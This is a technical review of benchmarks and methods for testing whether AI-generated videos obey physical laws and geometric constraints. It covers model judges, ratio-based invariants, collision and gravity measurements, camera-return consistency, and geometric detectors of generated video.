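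The answer key can also come from physics instead of people's opinions. *Principia* (Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on pairs of objects whose motions must be related in a fixed way. For example, two blocks of different mass that start together on identical ramps should reach the bottom at the same time. The researchers used a physics simulator to make the clips that break these relations, because the errors of video generators often come with visual glitches that could give the answer away.

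Gemini 3 Flash, the best of four vision-language models, gave the right verdict 66 percent of the time on average (the paper's abstract gives 67). The other three scored between 50 and 55 percent, close to guessing. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 84 percent of the time about weights hanging from springs but averaged 50 percent on the other tests. Once the weights come to rest, a single frame shows how far each spring has stretched, while most of the other tests require comparing movements over time.

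Better instructions can help models judge physical plausibility. Milkey and colleagues measured the chance that a judge ranks a plausible video above an implausible one, so guessing scores 0.5. Many of the ten open models they tested scored near 0.5 when asked directly whether a video was plausible. Eight of the ten improved when asked about specific errors, such as objects vanishing or moving without contact. Qwen3-VL-32B rose from 0.55 to 0.75 on prompts without hidden properties. Gu and colleagues raised another model's score from 0.62 to 0.75 on the same kind of measure by having it describe the video first and telling it that the video was AI-generated. They suspect that models trained mostly on real footage tend to explain away whatever a video shows.

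Judges also differ in strictness. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.7's scores averaged 14.5 percent above people's, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's averaged 6.3 percent below. Asking Claude to reason in writing before scoring raised its average to 34.3 percent above people's. Gemini was too strict in at least one case, giving the lowest possible score to a teapot's reflection that people had rated 4.7 out of 5.

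Lin and colleagues also trained their own judge on the human ratings. Its average rating came within 1.1 percent of the human average on videos from Veo 3.1, a generator left out of the judge's training. A close average doesn't show that a judge can tell a good video from a bad one, because a judge that gave every video the average human score would also show no bias.

### Why a smooth video can win a high score

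A video generator can avoid physical errors by showing very little happening. In Milkey and colleagues' test, the robots generated by MAGI often stood almost still. MAGI completed only 6.7 percent of the tasks that involved hidden properties, but it had the highest average plausibility of the four generators. Gu and colleagues examined 50 failed videos from each of their 12 models. Pika had replaced the requested motion with a still or nearly still scene in 34 percent of its failures, compared with 4 percent for Open-Sora, a weaker model. Better generators may therefore gain some of their advantage by avoiding difficult events, so a plausibility score needs a separate check that the requested event took place.

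When something does move, a model judge may receive too few frames to show the motion. Gu and colleagues' judge received eight evenly spaced frames, which are about 0.7 seconds apart in a five-second clip. A ball dropped from one metre lands in 0.45 seconds, so its whole fall can happen between two frames. More frames do not fully solve the problem, since GPT-5.5 received eight frames per second in the PQSG test and still got about a third of the physics questions wrong.

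Judges can also report what they expect instead of what a video shows. In one video that Pothiraj and colleagues examined, smoke from burning paper shot out sideways like a flare, but GPT-5 described it as rising with a slight drift, as smoke normally does. A judge has little reason to doubt such an assumption when the video is smooth and the objects are familiar. Gu and colleagues likewise found that their judge gave attractive videos high scores even when the physics was only moderately accurate.

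Small numerical errors are hard for anyone to see. If gravity in a generated video is 20 percent too weak, a ball dropped from one metre takes 0.51 seconds to land instead of 0.45, a difference of just over one frame at 24 frames per second. Thozhiyoor and colleagues show a generated video in which a block appears to slide naturally down a ramp. The error became visible only in a video with two blocks, which should have arrived together but didn't. PhyGround's questions weren't designed to catch such errors. Its momentum question covers only whether objects move off in plausible directions after a collision, and Lin and colleagues left out energy because nobody can see it directly.

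Adding more judges does not help if they all make the same mistake. If raters expect a heavier block to slide faster, they will approve a video in which it does, and a model trained on their ratings will learn to approve it too. *Apple-π* (2026) compared its main judge with a second model and found that the two largely agreed on which generators were better. But the second model was sometimes more lenient toward motion that looked plausible but broke a physical law, so agreement on the ranking did not mean that they had detected the same errors.

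*PhyMetric* (2026) treats the majority answer of its 50 human raters as the upper limit on how well an automatic judge can do when a video is visually ambiguous. This limit applies only to judging by eye, because a program that tracks two falling blocks can detect that one landed two frames after the other, even if every rater thought they landed together.

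## Measuring physical laws in generated video

A program that tracks objects through a video can compare their motion with an equation, so the result doesn't depend on what a viewer expects to see. Most tests of this kind follow the same steps:

1. The tester prepares a first frame that sets up an experiment, such as two balls held at different heights, and a prompt that describes what happens next.
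2. The video generator continues the scene, usually several times.
3. A segmentation model outlines each object in every frame, and the tester records how the outline moves.
4. Software looks for events in these tracks. For example, a ball has hit the floor when it stops moving down and starts moving up near ground level.
5. The tester works out lengths, times and angles from the events, puts them into the equation, and converts the mismatch into a score.

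A clip can fail before its motion is checked against the equation. If the balls hover, merge or turn into something else, there is no fall to measure. Benchmarks score such clips differently, and the scoring method heavily affects their totals.

### Why testers use ratios

The obvious way to test a falling ball is to calculate its acceleration and compare it with the real value of g, 9.8 m/s². A ball that falls from rest covers a height H = ½gT² in time T, if air resistance is negligible. The tester doesn't have H and T, only a height h in pixels and a time t in frames. If a metre covers s pixels and a second of the event takes f frames, then h = sH and t = fT, so

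h/t² = sg / (2f²)

To calculate g from this, the tester needs both s and f. The tester can't reliably infer s from a generated video of a ball on a plain floor, because the ball could be the size of a marble or a melon. The file specifies how many frames to play per second, but this may be the wrong value for f, because the generator may have imitated slow-motion footage. If a clip at 24 frames per second shows the fall at half speed, a tester who uses f = 24 will calculate a quarter of the true acceleration.

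Two balls falling side by side in the same clip share s, f and g. The right-hand side of the equation is therefore the same for both, whatever its value, and the tester can check that

h₁/t₁² = h₂/t₂²

Other relational invariants come from the same trick, which is to arrange the law so that everything unknown sits in a factor that both objects share. Sometimes a quantity drops out even earlier. Gravity pulls a block down a ramp with a force of mg sin θ, and friction resists with μmg cos θ, where θ is the angle of the ramp and μ measures how rough the contact is. Dividing the net force by the mass gives

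a = g(sin θ − μ cos θ)

A block's acceleration as it slides down a ramp doesn't depend on its mass, so a heavy block and a light one made of the same material should reach the bottom together. A pendulum of length l swings with period 2π√(l/g), so quadrupling the length should double the period. A hollow cylinder rolls down a ramp more slowly than a solid one of the same mass and radius, because more of its mass is far from the axis. An ideal thin-walled cylinder takes √(2/1.5), or about 1.15, times as long as the solid one.

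The unknown factor cancels only if both objects share it. They must be at the same distance from the camera, so that a metre covers the same number of pixels for each, and time must pass evenly through the clip. Any error in the shared factor also cancels. Two balls that fall under the Moon's gravity in an ordinary kitchen will pass the test, because g drops out of the comparison along with the scale and the frame rate.

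### Paired objects in Principia

Thozhiyoor and colleagues used these relations to test video generators as well as model judges. They filmed pairs of real objects, using mechanical guides to release most of them at the same moment, and discarded takes in which a ball spun or drifted sideways. This left 401 scenes. They took the first frame of each, removed the experimenter and the apparatus with an image editor, and varied some of the backgrounds to make 529 starting frames. Six generators then continued the scenes.

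The score compares the two values that should be equal, a and b:

S = 1 − |a − b| / (a + b)

In the gravity test, a and b are the two values of h/t². Suppose the balls fall 400 and 100 pixels. The first ball should take twice as long to land as the second. If the generator makes them land after 30 and 20 frames, a is 400/900, or about 0.44, b is 100/400, or 0.25, and the score is 0.72.

That score is fairly high for a ball that took 1.5 times as long to fall when it should have taken twice as long. Even if both balls landed on the same frame, as though height made no difference, the score would be 0.4.

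| Test | What should hold | Real footage | Wan2.2-14B | Gemini Omni | Veo 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity | Fall time goes as the square root of height | 0.93 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| Bounce | Both balls rebound to the same fraction of their drop height | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Friction | Blocks of different mass arrive together | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Rolling | The hollow cylinder is slower by a fixed ratio | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
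| Pendulum | Period goes as the square root of length | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| Spring | Stretch is proportional to mass | 0.88 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| Projectile | The ball released higher lands farther away | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Momentum | The block that should slide farther does | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| Average | | 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.41 | 0.38 |

The smaller Wan model and two versions of Cosmos 2.5 averaged between 0.15 and 0.21. All six generators scored about 0.8 on VBench, a widely used benchmark of visual quality. Thozhiyoor and colleagues infer that visual quality and physical accuracy are nearly unrelated, but the six visual scores vary too little to establish that.

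The totals combine failures to produce the expected motion with errors in that motion. A clip scores 0 if an object doesn't move mostly in the expected direction, and that 0 counts toward the average. (The paper's main text describes this step as filtering the clips out, but the appendix specifies the zero.) A model that showed the balls falling in only half its clips and scored 0.84 on those would average 0.42, the same as the top-scoring model. In one example from the smaller Cosmos model, which averaged 0.04 on the rolling test, the cylinders never rolled. The low totals are good evidence that these generators can't reliably stage a simple experiment, but weaker evidence about how objects move once the experiment starts.

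In the momentum test, balls roll down a ramp into wooden blocks. The paper lists the distance a block slides as proportional to the ball's speed and also to its release height, but these can't both be true, because the ball's speed grows with the square root of the height. The block moves off at a speed proportional to the ball's, and friction stops it over a distance proportional to the square of that speed. Doubling the height therefore doubles the distance but raises the speed by only 41 percent. The paper also gives the distance as inversely proportional to the block's mass, although the exact relation involves the ball's mass too. Neither error affects the results, because the researchers scored only whether the correct block went farther.

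Guessing would get that order right about half the time, but the best of the six generators did so only 7 percent of the time. Most clips therefore probably never reached the point where one block could move ahead of the other. In one Veo 3.1 clip, both blocks slid the same distance, and in a Cosmos clip, the balls hopped onto the blocks.

The scores for real footage suggest that measurement error explains little of the gap, though generated blocks can change shape partway down a ramp, which makes them harder for software to measure than real ones. Simulated camera movement barely changed the scores for real footage, except in the projectile test. There, a sideways pan of 10 percent cut the score from 1.00 to 0.42 because it shortened one ball's apparent range and reversed the order of the ranges.

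### Forty experiments and a gate

Principia covers only mechanics. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) applies the same approach to 40 experiments that also include light entering water, melting ice, magnets and soap bubbles. An image generator made the first frames. Many of the experiments use ratios within a single motion. For example, a ball launched at 45 degrees should rise a quarter of the horizontal distance it travels before returning to its starting height, whatever its launch speed.

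Eight models generated four clips per experiment, 1,280 in all. Seedance 2.5 came first with 57.76 out of 100, followed by MiniMax H3 with 54.89 and Cosmos 3 Super with 42.46. The weakest, CogVideoX1.5, scored 18.81. Averaging the published scores by field gives these results:

| Field | Experiments | All eight models | Seedance 2.5 | MiniMax H3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid levels and floating | 3 | 68 | 74 | 85 |
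| Sand piles and funnels | 2 | 51 | 69 | 58 |
| Pendulums | 4 | 50 | 72 | 67 |
| Surface tension and thick liquids | 4 | 45 | 55 | 66 |
| Light and perspective | 5 | 40 | 64 | 55 |
| Rolling, friction and balance | 6 | 40 | 50 | 58 |
| Electricity and magnetism | 6 | 32 | 48 | 49 |
| Falling, throwing and collisions | 5 | 28 | 46 | 47 |
| Freezing and melting | 5 | 20 | 62 | 26 |

Each clip's score combines a measurement with a verdict from a vision-language model. The model rates visual consistency, C, from 0 to 100, based on whether objects persist and the required event is visible. Separate software measures the physics and produces a score, P, also from 0 to 100. The total is

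S = 0.15C + 0.85P if C is at least 80
S = 0.15C if C is below 80

A clip with perfect physics gets a total score of 97 if a model judge scores its consistency at 80, but only 11.85 if the consistency score is 79.

The rule affects the ranking. VBVR-Wan2.2, a variant of Wan, has a higher average physics score than Cosmos 3 Super (37.5 against 35.4), but its overall score is almost five points lower. Wan2.2's clips of freezing water averaged 95.8 for physics but 0 overall, because the judge gave them no marks for consistency.

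The gate is needed because the physics score can be high even when nothing happens. Ice takes up about 9 percent more space than water, so the level in a straight-sided glass should rise by 9 percent as the water freezes. The software converts an error e into a mark of 1/(1 + e/a), where a is a tolerance that Gao and colleagues chose for each measurement. For freezing water, a is 1. If the water never freezes and the level stays the same, e is 0.09 and the mark is 0.92. The clip also gets full marks because the glass keeps its width, which brings its physics score to 96. Similarly, in an experiment with two blocks on a tilting board, a clip in which neither block slides still gets 70. In cases like these, the result depends mostly on the judge's verdict on whether the event took place.

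Comparing scores across fields is also risky because the tolerances differ. All eight models scored above 93 on an experiment in which liquid settles in two connected tubes, and Gao and colleagues present this as broad success. But a clip would lose only 9 percent of the marks for level if the two levels differed by a tenth of the picture's height. Similarly, a clip in which a reflected laser beam leaves the mirror 30 degrees off course can still get three-quarters of the marks for angle. The tolerances for free fall are much stricter, and the models averaged 27 on it.

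Gao and colleagues checked the measurements on 480 simple animations that obey the laws exactly. With the gate switched off, these averaged 97.5, so the software seldom penalizes lawful motion, at least when the objects are easy to track. Showing that it catches unlawful motion would require animations with known errors. The measured scores agreed with people somewhat better than a model judge's scores did. They matched a human rater's ordering of pairs of clips, including ties, 51.6 percent of the time, compared with 43.4 percent for the judge and 56.6 percent for a second human.

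### Momentum and energy in collisions

Ratios are less help in a collision, where the tester has to add up the momentum of objects that move in different directions. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physics-Grounded Benchmark for Multi-Agent Dynamics in World Models*, describe CrashTwin, which tests generated car crashes by reconstructing them in metres. Their software estimates how far away each car is, subtracts the camera's own movement and smooths the resulting paths. The researchers assign each car a mass, from the simulator's records or from the type of vehicle, and compare motion in the quarter-second before the impact with motion in the quarter-second after it. The momentum error is

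J = |p_after − p_before| / (m₁|v₁| + m₂|v₂|)

where p is the total momentum and v₁ and v₂ are the velocities before impact. Suppose a 1,500-kilogram car moving at 10 metres per second hits a parked car of the same mass. If the first car carries on at 10 and the second moves off at 5, the total momentum has risen by half, so J is 0.5. Energy of motion has risen by 25 percent. CrashTwin penalizes only gains in energy, because a real crash turns some of the motion into heat and bent metal.

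The eight models had average momentum errors between 0.68 and 0.96. As a baseline, Chen and colleagues report an error of 0.31 for the reference videos, most of which came from a simulator. For simulated crashes, the error was 0.08 when calculated from the simulator's own records and 0.27 when the same crashes were reconstructed from video. Reconstruction also produced an apparent energy gain of 0.21 where the records showed none. A momentum error of about 0.3 is therefore normal for a crash that obeys physical laws when measured this way, and the models did considerably worse.

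It is harder to tell how much worse their collisions were, because a clip in which the cars never touch gets a fixed error of 1. Cosmos-Predict2-14B had the lowest error, 0.68. A model whose crashes followed physical laws as closely as those in the reference videos would get the same score if its cars missed each other in 54 percent of clips. Often failing to produce the requested crash is a serious fault in a driving simulator, but it may have nothing to do with momentum.

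Chen and colleagues also trained one of the models further on crash videos, with momentum and energy errors as part of the training objective. Its momentum error fell from 0.89 to 0.65. Some of that gain may be specific to this test, because the model was trained on the same quantities that the test measures.

*PVBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures momentum and energy in more varied scenes, along with 23 other physical properties. Its prompts specify the ratio of the objects' masses, so the software doesn't have to estimate it. Each error is converted to a score from 1 to 5. The cutoffs are lenient, since a momentum error below 30 percent scores 5 and one between 60 and 100 percent still scores 3.

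Even so, none of the six models averaged above 2.83 for momentum, whether it started from text alone or from text and an image. Their averages for mechanics and conservation laws ranged from 19 to 30 out of 100, with Seedance 2.5 scoring highest, while they scored between 36 and 53 on geometry. Adding a starting image raised the mechanics scores of three models and lowered those of the other three.

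Chen and colleagues compared their marks with human ratings of 15 clips for each property and found correlations of 0.64 for momentum and 0.83 for energy. They acknowledge that most of the benchmark has no reference videos. This matters because CrashTwin's baseline shows how much tracking and depth estimation can add to the apparent error, even when a collision obeys physical laws. PVBench's cutoffs are lenient, so its low marks for momentum probably reflect real violations, but the marks don't show how large those violations are.

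### Estimating gravity itself

To detect a generator that gives every object the Moon's gravity, a tester must know the video's scale. In *WorldBench*, Upadhyay, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put a checkerboard of known size behind the objects they filmed and let the objects move only at a known distance from the camera. The software can then convert pixels into metres, fit a curve to an object's positions and calculate its acceleration. On real footage, this gave 9.78 m/s² for dropped objects and 9.85 m/s² for thrown ones, close to the true 9.81 m/s².

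Similar setups measured other constants. A steel block sliding down a ramp gives the friction, and a steel ball sinking through a liquid gives the viscosity, or thickness, because the ball sinks more slowly in a thicker liquid. The method measured honey's viscosity at 13.8 pascal-seconds, compared with a reference value of 14.1.

Generated videos were far less accurate than this. In simulated scenes, falling objects accelerated at an average of 5.8 m/s² in Kling 3.0's videos and 1.2 m/s² in Runway Gen-4.5's. The average for CogVideoX was slightly below zero, so its objects tended to accelerate upward. These three models started from a single image, which can't show whether an object is already moving. Cosmos models received the opening frames of a video and did better on the whole, with Cosmos 2.5 averaging 10.5 m/s².

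A model can average close to 9.8 and still get gravity wrong. Cosmos 2.5's results had a standard deviation of 3.9, about ten times the 0.38 for real drops, so many of its falls were much too fast or too slow. Its average also depended on the scene, and was 4.8 in continuations of filmed drops. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that models perform similarly on filmed and simulated scenes, but in their free-fall results, both versions of Cosmos 2 averaged more than 8 in filmed scenes and only about 4 in simulated ones.

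A checkerboard sets the scale for length but not for time, so this method still can't distinguish slow motion from weak gravity. A fall under normal gravity, played 2.8 times too slowly, would give the same 1.2 m/s² as Runway's average. That may not be an error in a film, but it is one for a robot that has to catch the object, whether the cause is weak gravity or slow playback. The slowed clip would pass a check based on Principia's ratios, so the two methods can disagree about the same video even when both measure it accurately.

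The models failed differently on liquids. Upadhyay and colleagues calculated how often a model made one material more viscous or higher in friction than another. Most models reliably gave rubber more friction than plastic, but their ordering of glycerine, corn syrup and honey was close to chance. They tended to treat unusual materials like average ones.

Of the five benchmarks, only Principia tests Gemini Omni, and only the Last Exam tests Cosmos 3. None tests Genie 4 or GWM Worlds 2, which let users move through the scene. That movement would distort any measurement that relies on a fixed camera, so testers would have to hold the view still or reconstruct the camera's movement, as CrashTwin does.

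### Comparing with real events

A tester can film an event, give the generator the beginning and compare its continuation with the rest of the film, instead of testing a law. This works for splashes, tumbling boxes and other events that are hard to reduce to an equation. Physics-IQ, a 2025 benchmark by Motamed and colleagues, measures how far the regions where something moves in the generated continuation overlap with those in the film. *PVBench*, by Chen and colleagues, reports that Physics-IQ's creators acknowledge this overlap is a stand-in for physical quantities. Gao and colleagues, citing a 2026 study by Rädsch and colleagues, say the scores are also sensitive to the quality of the filmed reference and to how well the two videos line up.

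The other half of WorldBench makes this kind of comparison using 425 simulated and 44 filmed videos of events such as a ball rolling behind a pillar or a row of dominoes falling. For each frame, the software divides the area where the generated and reference objects overlap by the total area they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1. One Cosmos model averaged 0.45 over the first 33 frames but only 0.26 over 121 frames.

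For small objects, even slight position errors sharply lower the overlap score. If a generator draws a ball half its width from where the reference ball was, the score is 0.24, and at a full width it is zero. A ball that rolls a little too slowly can therefore score the same as one that vanishes. Over many clips, the scores still agree well with human judgment. When 50 people rated the quality of motion in a sample of the videos, their ratings had a correlation of 0.85 with the overlap scores.

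A more serious problem is that a reference video shows only one outcome. Thozhiyoor and colleagues object that scoring a generator on how closely it matches a recorded path penalizes it for showing a different but equally possible future. For example, a coin spinning on a table in the first frame may land on either side. If the reference video shows it landing on tails, every rollout with heads would count as an error.

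For events with random outcomes, the tester can generate many rollouts and check whether the outcomes are distributed correctly. A fair coin tossed 100 times gives between 40 and 60 heads about 96 percent of the time. If a generator shows heads in 95 of 100 rollouts, its distribution is wrong, even though each clip on its own obeys every physical law. A generator can also make the opposite error and vary something that physics fixes, as Cosmos 2.5 did with gravity.

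A test of spread needs far more video than the other methods. In Thozhiyoor and colleagues' tests, Wan2.2-14B took 66 minutes to make one clip on a single high-end graphics processor, so 100 rollouts of one scene would take more than four days. The tester must also know the right spread. Symmetry gives the right spread for a coin toss, but finding out how often a pedestrian waiting at a curb steps into the road requires counting real cases.

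## Geometric tests and the detection of generated video

Testing a law of motion requires something to fall, roll or collide, whereas geometric constraints apply even to an empty room, because a camera turns a solid scene into a flat picture according to fixed rules. *World Models' Last Exam in Physics* includes a few optics tasks, but testers can apply geometric tests to almost any footage, even if its origin is unknown.

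### Lines, shadows and a marked rod

The vanishing point of parallel lines depends on their direction relative to the camera, so the point can move only in certain ways during a video. If the camera slides sideways without turning, every vanishing point must stay fixed in the frame. If the camera turns, the vanishing points must shift by amounts that fit a single rotation. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a two-degree turn moves a vanishing point from the centre of the frame by about 35 pixels. If the point jumps back and forth while the camera turns smoothly, the scene isn't rigid.

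Shadows allow a similar test. Light travels in straight lines, so a small lamp, a point on an object and that point's shadow all lie on one line. A tester can draw a line in the picture from each shadow point through the point that cast it. These lines must all cross at the lamp. If the light source is the sun and it is behind the camera, they meet when extended the other way, past the shadows. Like the vanishing-point test, this one needs at least three lines. It also assumes a single small light source, so a second lamp or a wide window can cause a false alarm. Comparing shadow directions by eye is less reliable, because the parallel shadows that the sun casts from upright posts on flat ground can converge in a photograph, as railway rails do.

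The cross-ratio applies to four points A, B, C and D in order along a straight line:

(AC · BD) / (BC · AD)

Here AC is the distance from A to C, and so on. Perspective changes distances and simple ratios. If a rod with evenly spaced marks points away from the camera, the marks bunch together toward the far end. The cross-ratio stays the same. A camera sends a mark at position t on the rod to the image position

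x(t) = (pt + q) / (rt + s)

where p, q, r and s depend on the camera and the rod's placement. The distance between the images of marks at t and u is therefore

x(t) − x(u) = (ps − qr)(t − u) / ((rt + s)(ru + s))

Each mark appears once in the numerator of the cross-ratio and once in the denominator, so all the factors that involve the camera cancel. Any other number that perspective preserves for four points on a line is a function of the cross-ratio, according to *Generalize cross-ratios in n-dimensional Plane-Based Geometric Algebra* (2026).

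| | Positions of the marks | AC · BD | BC · AD | Cross-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rod itself | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 4 | 3 | 1.333 |
| A true perspective view | 0, 0.25, 0.4, 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.075 | 1.333 |
| A generated frame | 0, 0.25, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.1125 | 0.1 | 1.125 |

If the lens keeps straight lines straight, no camera position could make the same rigid rod look as it does in the generated frame. If one unit is 1,000 pixels, misplacing the third mark by five pixels would change the true value by only about 0.03, so a small tracking error can't explain the gap.

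The cross-ratio of four fence posts in a row is a relational invariant because it must be the same in every frame. The tester can check this without knowing the real spacing between the posts. None of the studies below uses the cross-ratio.

### What people miss

People are poor at noticing geometric errors by eye. In a 2010 experiment by Farid and Bravo, viewers looked at computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. They caught nearly every inconsistency when shadows ran in opposite directions, but did only slightly better than chance when the shadows came from two light positions on the same side of the room, according to *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?*

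People also have trouble judging photographs. Sophie Nightingale of the University of Warwick and her colleagues showed altered and original photos to more than 1,300 people. In the first of two experiments, people classified 60 percent correctly on average, according to Axios' *We aren't very good at spotting fake photos* (2017). Some alterations were physically implausible, such as shadows from two sources, but others were ordinary, such as whitened teeth. *Can people detect errors in shadows and reflections?* tested people on scenes that contained enough information for a geometric check, and they still missed many of the errors. This suggests that people don't make such checks automatically or think to make them deliberately. These experiments used still images that people had edited or built on a computer, so they don't show how well viewers judge AI video.

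Vision-language models also do badly. *GenVideoLens* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 of them on 15 kinds of error in 400 convincing generated videos. The best F1 scores were 0.68 for texture, 0.23 for reflections and parallax, and 0.19 for lighting and shadows. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the errors and most of the errors it reports are real. However, seven graduate students produced most of the answer key by eye. If they missed subtle shadow errors, as other people do, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

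### Classifiers without pixels

In *Shadows Don't Lie and Lines Can't Bend!*, Sarkar, Mai and colleagues (2023) trained three classifiers to recognize generated images using only geometric features extracted from them. One received line segments, another received a map of how each pixel is oriented relative to the horizon and vanishing points, and the third received the outlines of objects and their shadows.

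They tested these classifiers on real and generated images that an ordinary pixel-based classifier couldn't tell apart. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a classifier rates a random generated image as more likely to be fake than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The pixel classifier scored about 0.5 on these images, while the line classifier reached 0.82 on indoor scenes and the perspective classifier 0.84 on outdoor scenes. The classifiers were trained on images by one generator, Kandinsky. They also worked on images by DALL-E 3, Adobe Firefly and others, but not on images by DeepFloyd.

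The classifiers often responded to real mistakes. In one image, the shadow classifier singled out two chairs whose shadows implied different light sources. But a classifier can also detect generated images without finding an impossible scene. If a generator draws more short lines than photographs usually contain, the classifier can use that difference even when every line is in correct perspective. Sarkar and colleagues found that simple statistical differences in the geometric features were enough to beat chance, though their trained classifiers did better.

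Researchers suspected that image generators would need a new design, not just more data, to get geometry right. Those generators are now three years old, and current video models face a harder test because their frames must agree with one another as the camera moves.

### When the camera leaves and returns

A generated street doesn't have to match a real one, so either a bakery or a bank could be around the corner. But if the camera turns the corner and shows a bakery, the bakery should still be there when the camera goes back and turns the corner again. A test can therefore check the second view against the first, provided that nothing was supposed to change in between.

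The tester first has to confirm that the camera returned to its starting position or direction. *WorldExam* (2026) estimates the camera's path from the video. It accepts a return if the camera's distance from the start falls to within 10 percent of the greatest distance it reached or, for a turn, if the camera comes within five degrees of its original direction.

A camera that hardly moves causes the opposite problem, because its last frame will match the first without any memory. *MemoBench* (2026) found that models without camera controls inflated their consistency scores in this way. *WBench* (2026) therefore scores a round trip as

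r × min(1, (1 − m) / 0.15)

where r is the similarity between the first frame and the return frame, and m is the lowest similarity to the first frame among ten frames in between. A nearly still clip with r = 0.95 and m = 0.94 scores only 0.38. A clip that moves well away and comes back with r = 0.8 and m = 0.5 keeps its full 0.8.

Two other benchmarks provide better references. *R2M-Bench* (2026) compares the match when the camera returns with matches between other frames in the same video, because similarity also depends on a model's image quality and how far its camera moves. *Learning to Retrieve* (2026) reverses a camera path from real footage, so every generated frame on the way back can be compared with a real one.

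The largest comparison, *Orbia* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026), covers 27 models. It moves each model's camera along six kinds of path, such as a sideways move and an orbit around an object, and scores three kinds of consistency: whether the video preserves what the starting image showed, whether it preserves content the model added, and whether its views fit a single three-dimensional scene. To test the third, software estimates the depth of each surface and checks whether the estimates agree across frames. It also builds a scene from 64 frames and tests how well that scene predicts 16 others.

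| Model | Follows the camera path | Visual quality | Keeps the starting scene | Keeps invented content | Fits one 3D scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SolarWM-H3 | 80 | 75 | 69 | 70 | 69 |
| Gen3C | 76 | 68 | 75 | 69 | 60 |
| Genie 3 | 55 | 74 | 61 | 54 | 61 |
| LingBot-World v2 | 58 | 75 | 62 | 52 | 57 |
| Seedance 2.5 | 43 | 77 | 73 | 68 | 73 |
| Kling 3.0 | 39 | 77 | 69 | 63 | 71 |
| Cosmos 3 Super | 28 | 79 | 66 | 70 | 75 |

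Among the 19 models with camera or action controls, visual quality was only weakly related to average consistency, with a rank correlation of 0.33. LingBot-World v2 had the second-best visual quality in this group but ranked 14th for how well its videos fit a single scene.

The last three models in the table take camera directions as text. They did well on consistency but often failed to follow the requested path. Lu and colleagues conclude that such models can generate coherent scenes but struggle to move the camera through them as instructed. That may be right, but contradictions are also less likely to appear when the camera covers less of a scene.

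In *Current World Models Lack a Persistent State Core* (2026), Gen3C brought an object back in 73 percent of clips and kept the starting scene best, possibly because it stores the surfaces it has already shown in a three-dimensional cache and uses them to guide new frames. But SolarWM-H3 came first overall without stored geometry, and Voyager came near the bottom with it.

On a simple path forward and back, the average score of the 19 controllable models for keeping invented content fell from 66 in 22-second videos to 41 in minute-long ones. The videos may not look much worse, though. Over a minute, Wan 2.7 lost 16 points for agreement between nearby views but only 3 for visual quality.

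### From geometry to detection

The first practical use of these constraints is to tell generated video from camera footage. *Grab-3D* (Chen, Karaoglu and Gevers, 2025) does this by tracking vanishing points. It finds line segments in each frame and groups them by three perpendicular directions, such as the height, width and depth of a room. A neural network then receives the three vanishing points for every frame, along with how they change. The points tend to move smoothly in real footage but jitter and drift in generated video.

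The dataset has 5,542 videos of scenes in which only the camera moves. The network learned from real footage and videos generated by Wan 2.2 and CogVideoX. Its F1 score was 0.97 on new videos from those sources. On generators that were not in its training data, it scored 0.88 for Stable Video Diffusion and Gen-4, 0.85 for Veo 3 and 0.79 for Sora 2.

These are good results for unfamiliar generators, but geometry may not be the only cause. Most of the real clips ran at 30 frames per second and the CogVideoX clips at 8. The software takes 80 frames from a five-second segment, which at 8 frames per second contains only 40, so it probably has to repeat some. The vanishing points don't move between two identical frames, which could mark a video as generated regardless of its geometry. Sora 2 was the only unfamiliar generator whose clips ran at 30 frames per second, and it was also the hardest to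 detect. The software also used camera settings measured for each real video and reused them for its generated counterpart, so part of the difference between real and generated videos could come from the processing.

He, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *MotionPhys*, followed moving points instead of vanishing points, so their method doesn't need a still scene. It tracks small patches of the picture over 8, 12 and 24 frames and calculates how sharply each path bends, how fast its direction changes and how abruptly its acceleration changes. The last quantity is called jerk. For four successive positions it is

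p₄ − 3p₃ + 3p₂ − p₁

A ball in free fall might be at positions 0, 1, 4 and 9, which gives a jerk of zero. If the last position were 10, the jerk would be 1. The method condenses all the paths into 504 statistics and passes them to a trained classifier.

MotionPhys classified 78.5 percent of videos correctly on the GenBuster++ benchmark. It recognized 72.8 percent of the generated videos and wrongly flagged 15.8 percent of the real ones. At those rates, if 10 of every 1,000 videos on a website were generated, it would catch about 7 of them and wrongly flag about 156 real videos.

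On a second benchmark, the classifier was trained on generated videos from Open-Sora alone, then tested on videos from Open-Sora and other generators. Its average AUC was 0.85, or 0.84 excluding Open-Sora. An ordinary video classifier averaged 0.84 with Open-Sora included, so the physical features gave little advantage.

Chen and colleagues covered parts of the frame, and accuracy fell only slightly until more than about half was hidden. In tests by He and colleagues, removing or replacing up to half of the tracked paths had little effect. Neither study reports accuracy after video compression, which matters because websites usually recompress uploaded videos. Long straight edges should survive compression better than faint pixel patterns, but these experiments don't establish that.

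### Named constraints and learned cues

Neither detector tests a physical law, although both start from physical ideas. No law requires jerk to be small, and a real ball's jerk is large when someone kicks it. MotionPhys uses a classifier to learn how the statistics of generated motion differ from those of real motion. A linear classifier given the same 504 statistics was right only 66 percent of the time, so MotionPhys's verdict depends on complicated combinations of them that are hard to express as a physical rule.

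Testing a video against a specific constraint gives a reason for the result that someone else can check. If a test finds that three shadows can't come from one lamp, another investigator can redraw the lines, repeat the measurements and look for a second lamp. A classifier's score of 0.9 may be good evidence that a video is generated, but it doesn't identify a false assumption or an impossible object, so it isn't evidence that the video violates physics.

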